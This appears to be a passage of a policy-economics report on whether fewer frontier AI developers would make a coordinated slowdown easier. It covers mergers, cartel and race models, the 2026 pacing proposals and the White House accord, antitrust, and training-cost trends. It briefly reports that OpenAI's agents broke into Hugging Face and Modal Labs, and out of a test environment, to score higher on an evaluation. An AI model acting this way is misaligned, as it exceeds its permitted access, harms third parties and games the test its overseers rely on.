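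The survivors could then move faster than any developer had before. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, if the four larger developers divided SpaceXAI's chips in proportion to the compute they already had, each would gain about 11% more. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, each could go about 5% faster. If all five merged, the new company would have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and could go nearly 90% faster than OpenAI did. If a lab as small as MiniMax dropped out, it would leave too few chips to make a visible difference.

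These figures cover only the fastest developer, not the combined output of all the labs. By the same square-root rule, five labs with one unit of compute each produce five units of research, while one lab with all the compute produces only about 2.2. Merging the five would speed up progress only if duplicated work or secrecy had kept their combined progress below about 2.2 times that of a single lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who consider the combined speed of all firms, expect a merger to slow progress.

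The failed lab's researchers would bring their knowledge to the survivors, which could end some of the duplication. Its customers would bring revenue, but serving them takes chips, so the survivors couldn't use all the chips they inherited for research. They might not want to, since in Gan's model, labs that inherit chips give customers a larger share of their compute.

### A single western project

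The pooling argument matters most if one developer gets everything. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if all western AGI development, which Forethought expects to be mostly American, were combined in one project. A government might combine it deliberately. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

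Forethought doubts that rising costs alone would leave only one project. Higher costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

A single project would have no western competitor to race. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation might restrain racing between separate companies anyway. Competitors can also make one another safer, because they look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

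#### China's response

Merging the American developers could increase the country's lead over China by combining all their AI chips in one project. A longer lead gives a country more time to pause when its AI becomes dangerous, so a merger that speeds up development at first could reduce racing later.

Forethought gives several reasons why this might fail. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project might be bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop and wait, however large its lead. If each country had one project, the world would have two main rivals, the number at which rivals are most reckless in Polborn's main case.

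If some developers closed because of higher costs, that would probably provoke China less than a merger ordered by the government. The closures would also free fewer chips for the leading developer, so both the benefit and the danger that Forethought describes would be smaller.

#### Security

A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to break into, and it could use the government's best protection. But it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than the separate companies had been together, it might also have more weak points, because it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects or require them to protect themselves, and is unsure whether merging them would make theft less likely.

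One commenter objected that Forethought was comparing projects at the same date when it should compare them at the same capability. Suppose a merged project builds a certain model in January and separate companies build equally capable ones in July. In January, the merged project has the more tempting model to steal. But a thief should want the July models just as much, and the merged project could probably guard its own better. Building the model six months earlier does leave less time to prepare for its other dangers.

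The reply was that China might try harder to steal even an equally capable model, because merging the American companies would signal that the United States considered AGI decisive. That extra effort would be a reaction to the merger, not to the model's capability, so the objection still removes part of Forethought's case.

Another commenter pointed out that a thief needs to break into only one of several projects. If attackers had a 50% chance of breaking into a single project and a 33% chance of breaking into each of three less attractive ones, they would have a 70% chance of getting into at least one of the three, assuming the attempts were independent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why three moderately secure companies can be easier to steal from than one.

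#### Concentrated power

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because of the power it would give to whoever controlled it. No western rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would push the project to sell its best models to the public. The project would also work closely with the government. A small group might find it easier to seize power in these conditions, perhaps with AI systems secretly made loyal to it.

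Laws could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But Forethought considers this weaker protection than having several projects, because a government can abandon a law more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it stresses that it is very uncertain. Two or three developers would keep some of the protection, because each would still have a rival that could expose it and compete for its customers.

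This conclusion depends partly on how likely humans are to lose control of AI altogether. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. People who think the chance is much higher have less reason to worry about which humans hold power and more reason to want few projects, because each project is another opportunity to build a dangerous system. If each project carried an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be about 10% with two projects and 23% with five.

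People who favor having several projects answer that one careful developer can make all the others safer. It might find and share a way to control advanced AI, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments and competitors had to respond. It could also prove that a safe model can succeed commercially, which would give other companies less excuse for neglecting safety. Having only two developers would reduce the chances of an accident, but it would also make it less likely that any developer was this careful.

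## The view that fewer developers could agree to slow down

Two developers might find it easier than five to agree to slow down, even if they compete just as hard. Each would have fewer parties to bargain with, fewer data centres to monitor, and a larger share in whatever the agreement protected. This argument comes from the economics of cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Courts don't enforce cartel agreements, so a cartel lasts only as long as every member would rather keep the agreement than break it. The same would be true of a voluntary agreement to slow down AI.

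### What holds a cartel together

Suppose N equal firms share a gain of G in every period in which they all keep their agreement, so that each gets G/N. A firm that breaks the agreement takes all of G once. The others then stop cooperating, and nobody gains anything again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next period compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is worth

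G/N + δG/N + δ²G/N + … = (G/N)/(1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth G. The agreement therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

For an agreement to hold, firms must give the next period a weight of at least 0.5 if there are two firms, 0.67 if there are three and 0.8 if there are five. Each extra firm reduces everyone's share of the gain but doesn't change the reward for cheating.

These numbers are harder to meet when a period is longer, a period being the time the other firms take to notice a breach and respond. A firm that discounts future income by 20% a year gives income a month away a weight of about 0.985, enough to sustain an agreement among up to 66 firms. If the others need a year, the weight is 0.83 and the limit is six firms. If they need two years, the limit is three. A fall from five developers to three would therefore matter a good deal if cheating stayed hidden for a year or two,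 but hardly at all if the others discovered it within a month.

### A race that someone can win

A cartel punishes members that cheat by taking away their future profits. A shop that secretly cuts its prices, for example, gains only briefly before it is punished. But a developer that secretly pushed ahead might build AI that improves itself and then stay ahead permanently, in which case the others could no longer punish it.

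Suppose that a firm that breaks the agreement has a chance w of winning outright, in which case it keeps all of G in every later period too. The condition then becomes

δ(1 − w) ≥ 1 − 1/N.

With δ at 0.95 and a 25% chance of winning outright, the left side is 0.71, so three firms could keep an agreement but four could not. With a 50% chance, not even two could. Enough patience can sustain an ordinary cartel of any size, but in a race even perfectly patient firms can't keep an agreement if w, the chance of winning outright, is greater than 1/N. The number of developers therefore matters more in a race than in a cartel, but an agreement among any given number of them is also less likely to hold.

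However, the cartel model leaves out a reason developers might keep an agreement to slow down. A developer that breaks the agreement and races ahead might cause a disaster that ruins it along with the others, whereas a cartel member that cheats endangers only the other members' profits.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this shared danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they finished in September 2026. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a steady speed g, which is less than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

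A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. If both firms keep to the threshold (pacing), their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. If both go at full speed, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. Suppose the risk above the threshold is a constant h per year. Racing together is then more profitable than pacing together if

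h < (1 − g)(α − β).

In that case, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. A firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, so no threat from its rival would stop it.

If a firm has a small lead over a rival that will never slow down, it can keep the frontier at the safe level by itself until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α in growth per year. Slowing down is worthwhile even for this firm if h is greater than (1 − g)α, so at that level of risk the two firms can't both go on racing. Between the two limits, the firms can either both keep pacing or both keep racing, because each does what it expects the other to do.

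Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 40% and cuts its rival's by 30%, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, only racing can last. Above 20%, only pacing is certain to be possible, and between those limits both are possible. If faster safety research made the threshold rise at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 10%. Faster safety research therefore makes a joint slowdown easier to keep, because the firms give up less growth while waiting for that research to catch up.

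These limits reflect only what the firms stand to lose. In the example, two firms would race at a 4% annual risk of disaster, which most other people would surely find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the harm to society.

The developers' situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not face this dilemma as long as they can see each other's progress. At low risk, both prefer to race. At intermediate risk, each would rather slow down if the other does, but must trust the other to do so. In one of their examples, a leader that slowed down against a rival determined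 to race would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make it race. Public promises can help here, though they would be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms' starting positions also matter. Firms that are level with each other but far above the threshold keep racing, because their existing models would remain dangerous throughout a long pause. A firm that is behind always races until it catches up, so lasting restraint between two firms begins only once the leader has let its rival draw level.

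### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers use their AI models internally before releasing them, so a competitor may learn of a breakthrough months late. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can race throughout that lag before its rival responds, and by then it has a lasting lead.

Hidden progress makes no difference when the risk is low enough to rule out pacing or high enough to make it attractive in any case. Between those levels, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 20% a year, two firms could tolerate a lag of at most about five months at a 6% annual risk of disaster, 11 months at 7% and 28 months at 10%. If the lag is longer than that, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

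Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to resident evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. When a developer holds back a powerful model for safety, its rivals go longer without seeing what it has, which makes later agreements harder to police unless an outsider reports on the unreleased model.

In this extension, only released models earn money or cause disasters. The assumption about disasters seems too optimistic, because the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were in an internal evaluation. If hidden models are also dangerous, a firm that cheats in secret risks a disaster from the first day, which should deter it somewhat.

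### Group size in the laboratory

Fudenberg and Koh's model always has two firms, so it can't show what a third would change. Economists have tested the effect of a third firm in experiments on ordinary markets, with volunteers acting as the firms.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, had groups of two, three, four and five people choose how much to produce. Each group stayed together for 25 rounds, and its members couldn't talk to one another. With a straight-line demand curve, theory predicts that two firms each pursuing their own profit will together produce 33% more than a cartel would, three firms 50% more and five firms 67% more. Some pairs colluded and produced less than predicted. Groups of three produced close to the predicted amount. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced even more than predicted.

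Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, ran experimental markets of two, four, six and eight firms in which the lowest-priced seller won all the customers, and let some groups exchange messages. Communication raised profits in groups of every size, but it helped medium-sized groups the most because pairs could already collude to some extent without it. Groups that had been able to communicate kept colluding successfully after the experimenters turned messaging off.

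If these results carried over to AI, a fall from five developers to two would help if the companies had to guess one another's intentions, but rather less if they could talk. Allowing them to talk might then achieve much of what a smaller field would, without anyone going out of business. But unlike real developers, the volunteers were equals, could see what had happened after each round, and could not win the game outright in round ten.

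### The attempts of 2026

The leading American developers came under pressure to slow down in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had led the company to pause its model training, Axios reported.

A week later, employees of several developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to set a pace for the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became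 necessary, so they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,171 signatures in an early version and 1,386 by mid-September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

Another signer, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, said the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That aim makes sense if Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case applies, because each developer would need to know that the others would also hold back. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

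By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back models, or had recently done so, without any formal agreement. The commentator Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag. The restraint may have been silent cooperation like that of the laboratory pairs, or it may have had other causes. Siegler wrote that the companies might have wanted to shut out competitors, cut their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. Both had also had frightening incidents of their own, which could have made each of them cautious regardless of what the other did.

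In September Amodei made the case for a joint slowdown openly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

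1. Each developer gives resident outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had backed the call by September 12. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed it. The leaders of at least four of the five largest American developers now publicly favoured slowing down. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but added that other forces were still pushing for speed.

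### Six signatures and no speed limit

The developers soon had a chance to turn their agreement into a commitment. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Five of the six companies were the developers with the most computing power in the country, so the signatories included almost every American frontier developer.

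Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control the six companies agreed on. A developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

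None of this limits speed, as Gan noted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Its audits would also do little to support a later speed limit. To detect cheating, rivals would need to know how capable a developer's unreleased models are, and an auditor can confirm that the developer's controls work without telling them this.

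This outcome doesn't fit well with the idea that the number of developers is the main obstacle. Within three weeks of the September call, five companies were few enough to meet, sign the same two-page document and promise to keep meeting. They agreed on controls that each could adopt without falling behind, but reached no agreement on pace, although most of their leaders had just asked for one. The host opposed new safety rules, and one of the six signers sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. A group of only three developers would have faced the same host and supplier.

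The missing limit has other possible explanations. The companies may have privately thought the risk too low to justify a slowdown, whatever they said in public, or they may have doubted that they could check on one another. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right, and having fewer developers would help only with the checking.

### What Anthropic's own delay achieved

By November, Amodei was putting more weight on law than on agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend it. Because the rule would apply to all developers,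 none would need to trust another.

Anthropic adopted milder versions of these measures on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

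The AI Futures Project put these steps into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because only one training run stops. Research continues, and the results go into the next model when its training begins.

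The waiting periods do better, provided they stay in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (proposed law) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the proposed law would gain less than half of the shortest delay that Amodei had hoped for in September, and Anthropic's training delay would gain less than 1% of it. Gan estimates that one lab could achieve about a quarter of what a limit on all three would achieve if it almost stopped its capabilities research, but Anthropic has not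 done this.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This case does not support the fear that investors would abandon any developer that slowed down, although the pause was only six weeks and they might have reacted differently to a longer one.

### Who stayed outside

No Chinese developer signed the accord. Neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although both still have teams working on frontier models, according to Siegler. A legal limit might not cover small American labs either, since Amodei's earlier proposals would exempt developers below a certain size.

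In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the most capable developer. A developer outside an agreement to slow down therefore does the agreement no harm until it catches up, after which it can undo the agreement completely. By Raschka's measure of its lag, Moonshot could reach the frontier in about three months if it kept its current pace while the American developers stopped. It would probably take longer, because a lab that partly copies the leaders has less to copy when they stop. But a delay of one or two years would almost certainly outlast the American lead.

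Lifland therefore thinks developers can't make the risk very small without an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

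Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the two countries as well as to two firms. If so, Amodei's combination would be hard to sustain, because an American policy of staying ahead would give China a reason to keep racing. But the model leaves out the possibility that a country would misuse the technology once it caught up, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting the lead.

Higher costs would mainly reduce the number of developers that are easiest to bring into an agreement, unless the increase applied worldwide. An American licence fee might leave three companies for the White House to negotiate with instead of five, but it would not reduce the number of Chinese developers and might send them some of the departing companies' customers. A worldwide rise in chip prices would affect both American and Chinese developers.

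### The antitrust obstacle

American developers that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. Courts condemn the plainest cases, such as price-fixing, whatever the justification. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. A pact to release fewer or weaker models resembles an agreement to restrict output. Amodei conceded in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

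In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the fear of prosecution can stop labs from cooperating even where the fear is mistaken. Felstead, a lawyer, lists ways they could work together, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety research, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. Some labs already cooperate on research funding and information exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Felstead thinks that binding commitments need direct agreements between labs. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits.

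The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000, but these were no longer in force after 2024. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new ones, and they took comments until April 24.

One reply came from Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, urged the agencies to set up safe harbours, meaning kinds of cooperation that they would ordinarily not challenge. These would cover joint research, common safety tests and standards, some sharing of technical information, and joint projects to secure land and electricity for data centres, but not "naked" agreements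 on price or output. Under such guidance, developers could safely cooperate to build faster, but cooperating to build more slowly would still carry legal risk.

Felstead suggests that Congress could go further by passing laws modelled on existing ones for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, companies that notify the government of a joint venture are judged under the rule of reason and face smaller damages if they lose in court. A similar law for safety agreements would reduce the legal risk to companies of a joint pause, though a court could still find that the pause did more harm than good.

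Sacks's complaint about a cartel has some merit. Companies that meet regularly, watch one another's progress and punish breaches could use the same arrangements to keep prices high. The volunteers in Fonseca and Normann's experiment kept colluding after they could no longer talk, so a ban on discussing prices might not be enough once the companies had learned to cooperate. The danger is greater with two or three developers than with five, because a price agreement, like a safety agreement, is easier to keep among fewer companies.

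Independent go-betweens could reduce this danger. Abbott recommends them for other sensitive exchanges of information, along with pooling data so that no company can identify another's. In an agreement on pace, resident evaluators could fill this role by reporting whether a developer had kept to the limit, without telling its rivals about its customers, prices or products. Their reports would also shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive.

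A limit set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a rule rather than an agreement with its competitors. It would also weaken the case for having fewer developers, because a regulator could impose a waiting period without the companies' consent and could inspect five companies nearly as easily as three.

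## Whether rising costs have thinned the field so far

Frontier models have become many times more expensive to train since 2016, mainly because developers chose to make them larger. A few developers have dropped out, but the number of companies close behind the leaders has grown. Rising costs seem to have done more to keep newcomers out of the leading group than to push existing members out.

### How fast training costs have risen

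*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. From 2016 to 2023, the cost of the final training run grew about 2.4-fold a year. GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. This is well below the usually quoted $100 million or more because it covers only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final run. Estimates based on cloud rental rates are roughly twice as high, and experiments and staff add more.

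Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, twenty times as much as using it for one training run. A lab that could rent chips therefore faced a much lower barrier to entry than one that had to buy them. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, a sum that only the best-funded organisations could raise.

Later estimates disagree about how fast costs have grown since. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the rate at 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures, in which training compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which used Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive known run at each date, found only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. The three rates lead to very different costs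 when applied to GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Implied cost of the largest run in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poleg | 2-fold | $400 million |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2.4-fold | $740 million |
| Epoch AI | 3.5-fold | $2.6 billion |

The lowest figure is probably too low. Poleg's chart can include only models whose cost someone could estimate, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that frontier labs are disclosing less. All three figures also leave out the experiments done before the final training run, and those experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

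The price of a whole training system has risen faster. According to the forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a system of the size leading developers use cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025. The post put the 2026 system at $35–45 billion, including the data-centre campus. MiniMax's total spending in the first nine months of 2025 was less than 1% of the 2026 figure.

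### Counting the developers

Published counts of frontier developers seem at first to show a rapid decline. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article about research by Korinek and Vipra, reported that 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* counted only five in mid-2025. A count based on model quality in the first half of 2026 might have included only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* describes Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as "long stuck in AI's second tier" until August 2026.

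But these counts use different tests, so the decline from 14 to five to three doesn't show that any company left the field. The 14 companies counted in October 2024 were those that could match GPT-4, which was then 19 months old. A company also stays on such a list after it stops developing models. To be among the five in 2025, a company had to be trying to build AGI and have enough compute for frontier training, an amount that rises every year. That test excluded DeepSeek, which had models close to the frontier but too few chips.

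Counting frontier developers by revenue gives an even smaller number. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* found that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the frontier market. Every other company that mainly develops models, including xAI before SpaceX bought it, was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025. That comparison excludes Google and Meta because they have other businesses.

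### Many firms in two countries

Results from the Herfindahl index, which rises as a market becomes more concentrated, also conflict. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, about the same as if 20 equal firms shared the market. When Akimitsu grouped the developers by country, the index for 2026 was about 5,500, higher than if two equal firms shared the market.

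Grouping firms by country raises the index whenever a country has more than one firm. If 20 firms each have 5% of a market, the index is 20 × 5² = 500. If ten are Chinese and ten American, the index by country is 2 × 50² = 5,000, although no firm has left or grown. The two published figures also come from different years, and the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%, which gives an index by country of about 4,000.

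The index by country has risen since 2023, when it was 2,977, while the index by developer has stayed near 500. By this measure, frontier AI has become more concentrated in two countries but not in a few firms. But Akimitsu's shares are based on the number of models released, so a lab that releases ten minor models counts for ten times as much as a lab that releases one outstanding model. The sample for 2025 also contains 164 "frontier" models, far more than were near the best level of their time. The five developers with the most compute had an index of about 2,220 among themselves, which describes the leading group better.

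Akimitsu also measured usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many companies' models. The index there was 1,149 in July 2026, and every company had less than a fifth of the traffic. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of it, although China's leading developers earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to switch between models, so its traffic is a poor guide to the whole market.

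### The same test at two dates

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) provide better evidence about whether the field has thinned, because they applied one test at different times. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, they used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%.

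One company can have several models in the top ten, so Raman and colleagues also counted developers. The OECD has tracked developers too, including those on its "economic frontier", meaning they offer the best available model at some price.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models (OECD) | January 2024 to April 2026 | From 9 to 47 |
| Developers with the best model at some price (OECD) | About three years to April 2026 | From 2 to 8 |
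| Developers within 100 points of the leader (Raman and colleagues) | July 2024 to September 2026 | 2.4 times as many |
| Developers within 200 points of the leader (Raman and colleagues) | July 2024 to September 2026 | 1.4 times as many |
| Equal-sized developers that would give the same index of OpenRouter usage (Raman and colleagues) | January 2025 to August 2026 | 2.7 times as many |

All five measures rose while training costs were climbing steeply, so higher costs have not thinned the field in this broad sense. But most of the growth has probably been among followers. A developer can reach the OECD's frontier with a modest model if it is cheap enough. LM Arena's voters may be unable to tell two models' good answers apart, even if one model is much better at a week-long programming task. Stanford HAI warns that many tests are becoming so easy that they can't distinguish between the best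 models.

Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most where they had been weakest. If a developer was ten points further behind in a category such as mathematics, its next model tended to gain 4.8 points more there. This is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers can catch up cheaply, but it doesn't show how the developers caught up. Raman and colleagues also don't claim that competition on the leaderboard caused the improvement.

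### Who left

Three well-funded start-ups largely gave up building their own frontier models in 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff in March, Amazon did much the same with Adept in June, and Google rehired Character.AI's founders in August. Each large company also paid to license the start-up's technology, and the start-ups continued with less ambitious plans.

Inflection is the clearest case of a developer leaving the frontier. According to Cottier and colleagues, its model Inflection-2 was among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, enough to buy the hardware for GPT-4 but at most about a quarter of a leading training system in 2024, so cost gave it a good reason to stop. Anthropic faced the same costs but survived because it found larger investors and businesses willing to pay for Claude,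 while Inflection's main product was a free chatbot. Both companies needed far more capital as costs rose, and having paying customers probably helped Anthropic raise it.

Adept gave the most direct evidence that cost mattered. It said that if it had kept to its original plan, it would have had to focus heavily on raising money for its models. But Adept had never had one of the best general-purpose models, so its departure did little to reduce the number of leading developers.

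Character.AI already had millions of users, and it said it would rely more on other companies' models because many more were now available. Cheap imitation can help followers survive, but it can also reduce the number of companies that train large models, because a company with a popular product no longer needs its own. Google rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Cost, customers and talent all played a part, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

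Some founders may also have hoped to sell from the start. *In AI, bigger firms mean faster progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes research on a "race to be acquired", in which start-ups work harder on new products in the hope that a large technology company will buy them. For a start-up with this aim, a sale is a success and might have happened even if training had stayed cheap. The research concerns technology start-ups generally, and there is no direct evidence that Inflection, Adept or Character.AI set out to be bought.

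### Mergers that kept a lab going

Some mergers have reduced the number of labs without any sign that a lab had run out of money. Google combined its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, when it was one of the world's richest companies and owned a very large number of chips.

SpaceX's merger with xAI in early 2026 kept xAI at the frontier, where it might otherwise have struggled to stay. xAI had the least compute of the five leading developers and little revenue, so it should have been the first to drop out if cost alone decided who survived. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) noted that the merger gave xAI access to capital. The number of developers stayed the same because SpaceX had no competing lab.

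xAI then rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year. This gave a leading developer some of the computing power that it might have gained if xAI had closed, while xAI stayed in business and expanded Colossus 2. In August 2026, its Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Axios.

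### Who arrived, and who came back

The dates when labs entered the field are the best evidence that higher costs keep newcomers out. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) lists 15 major AI labs and when each released its first model or, for the newest lab, when it started. Nine of the dates fall in 2023. Only two labs came later, Black Forest Labs, which generates images, and AMI Labs, which is trying to build something other than a language model.

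This slowdown has other possible causes. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 drew in many companies at once, and that wave would have passed even if costs had stayed the same. Baciak and colleagues also date Google DeepMind to 2023 because its two parts merged that year, although both were much older. Labs that began in 2025 have had little time to become major. The OECD's count of language-model developers rose by 38 after January 2024, so companies were still entering the field, though not at the top.

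The newcomers that got close to the frontier found different ways to pay for it. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and raised enough to buy chips on the scale of the leaders, and this capital was decisive. DeepSeek started the same year with money from High-Flyer, a trading firm, so it didn't have to win over outside investors or earn much from customers at first. It also needed talent, and its skill in using limited hardware let it compete without matching American spending.

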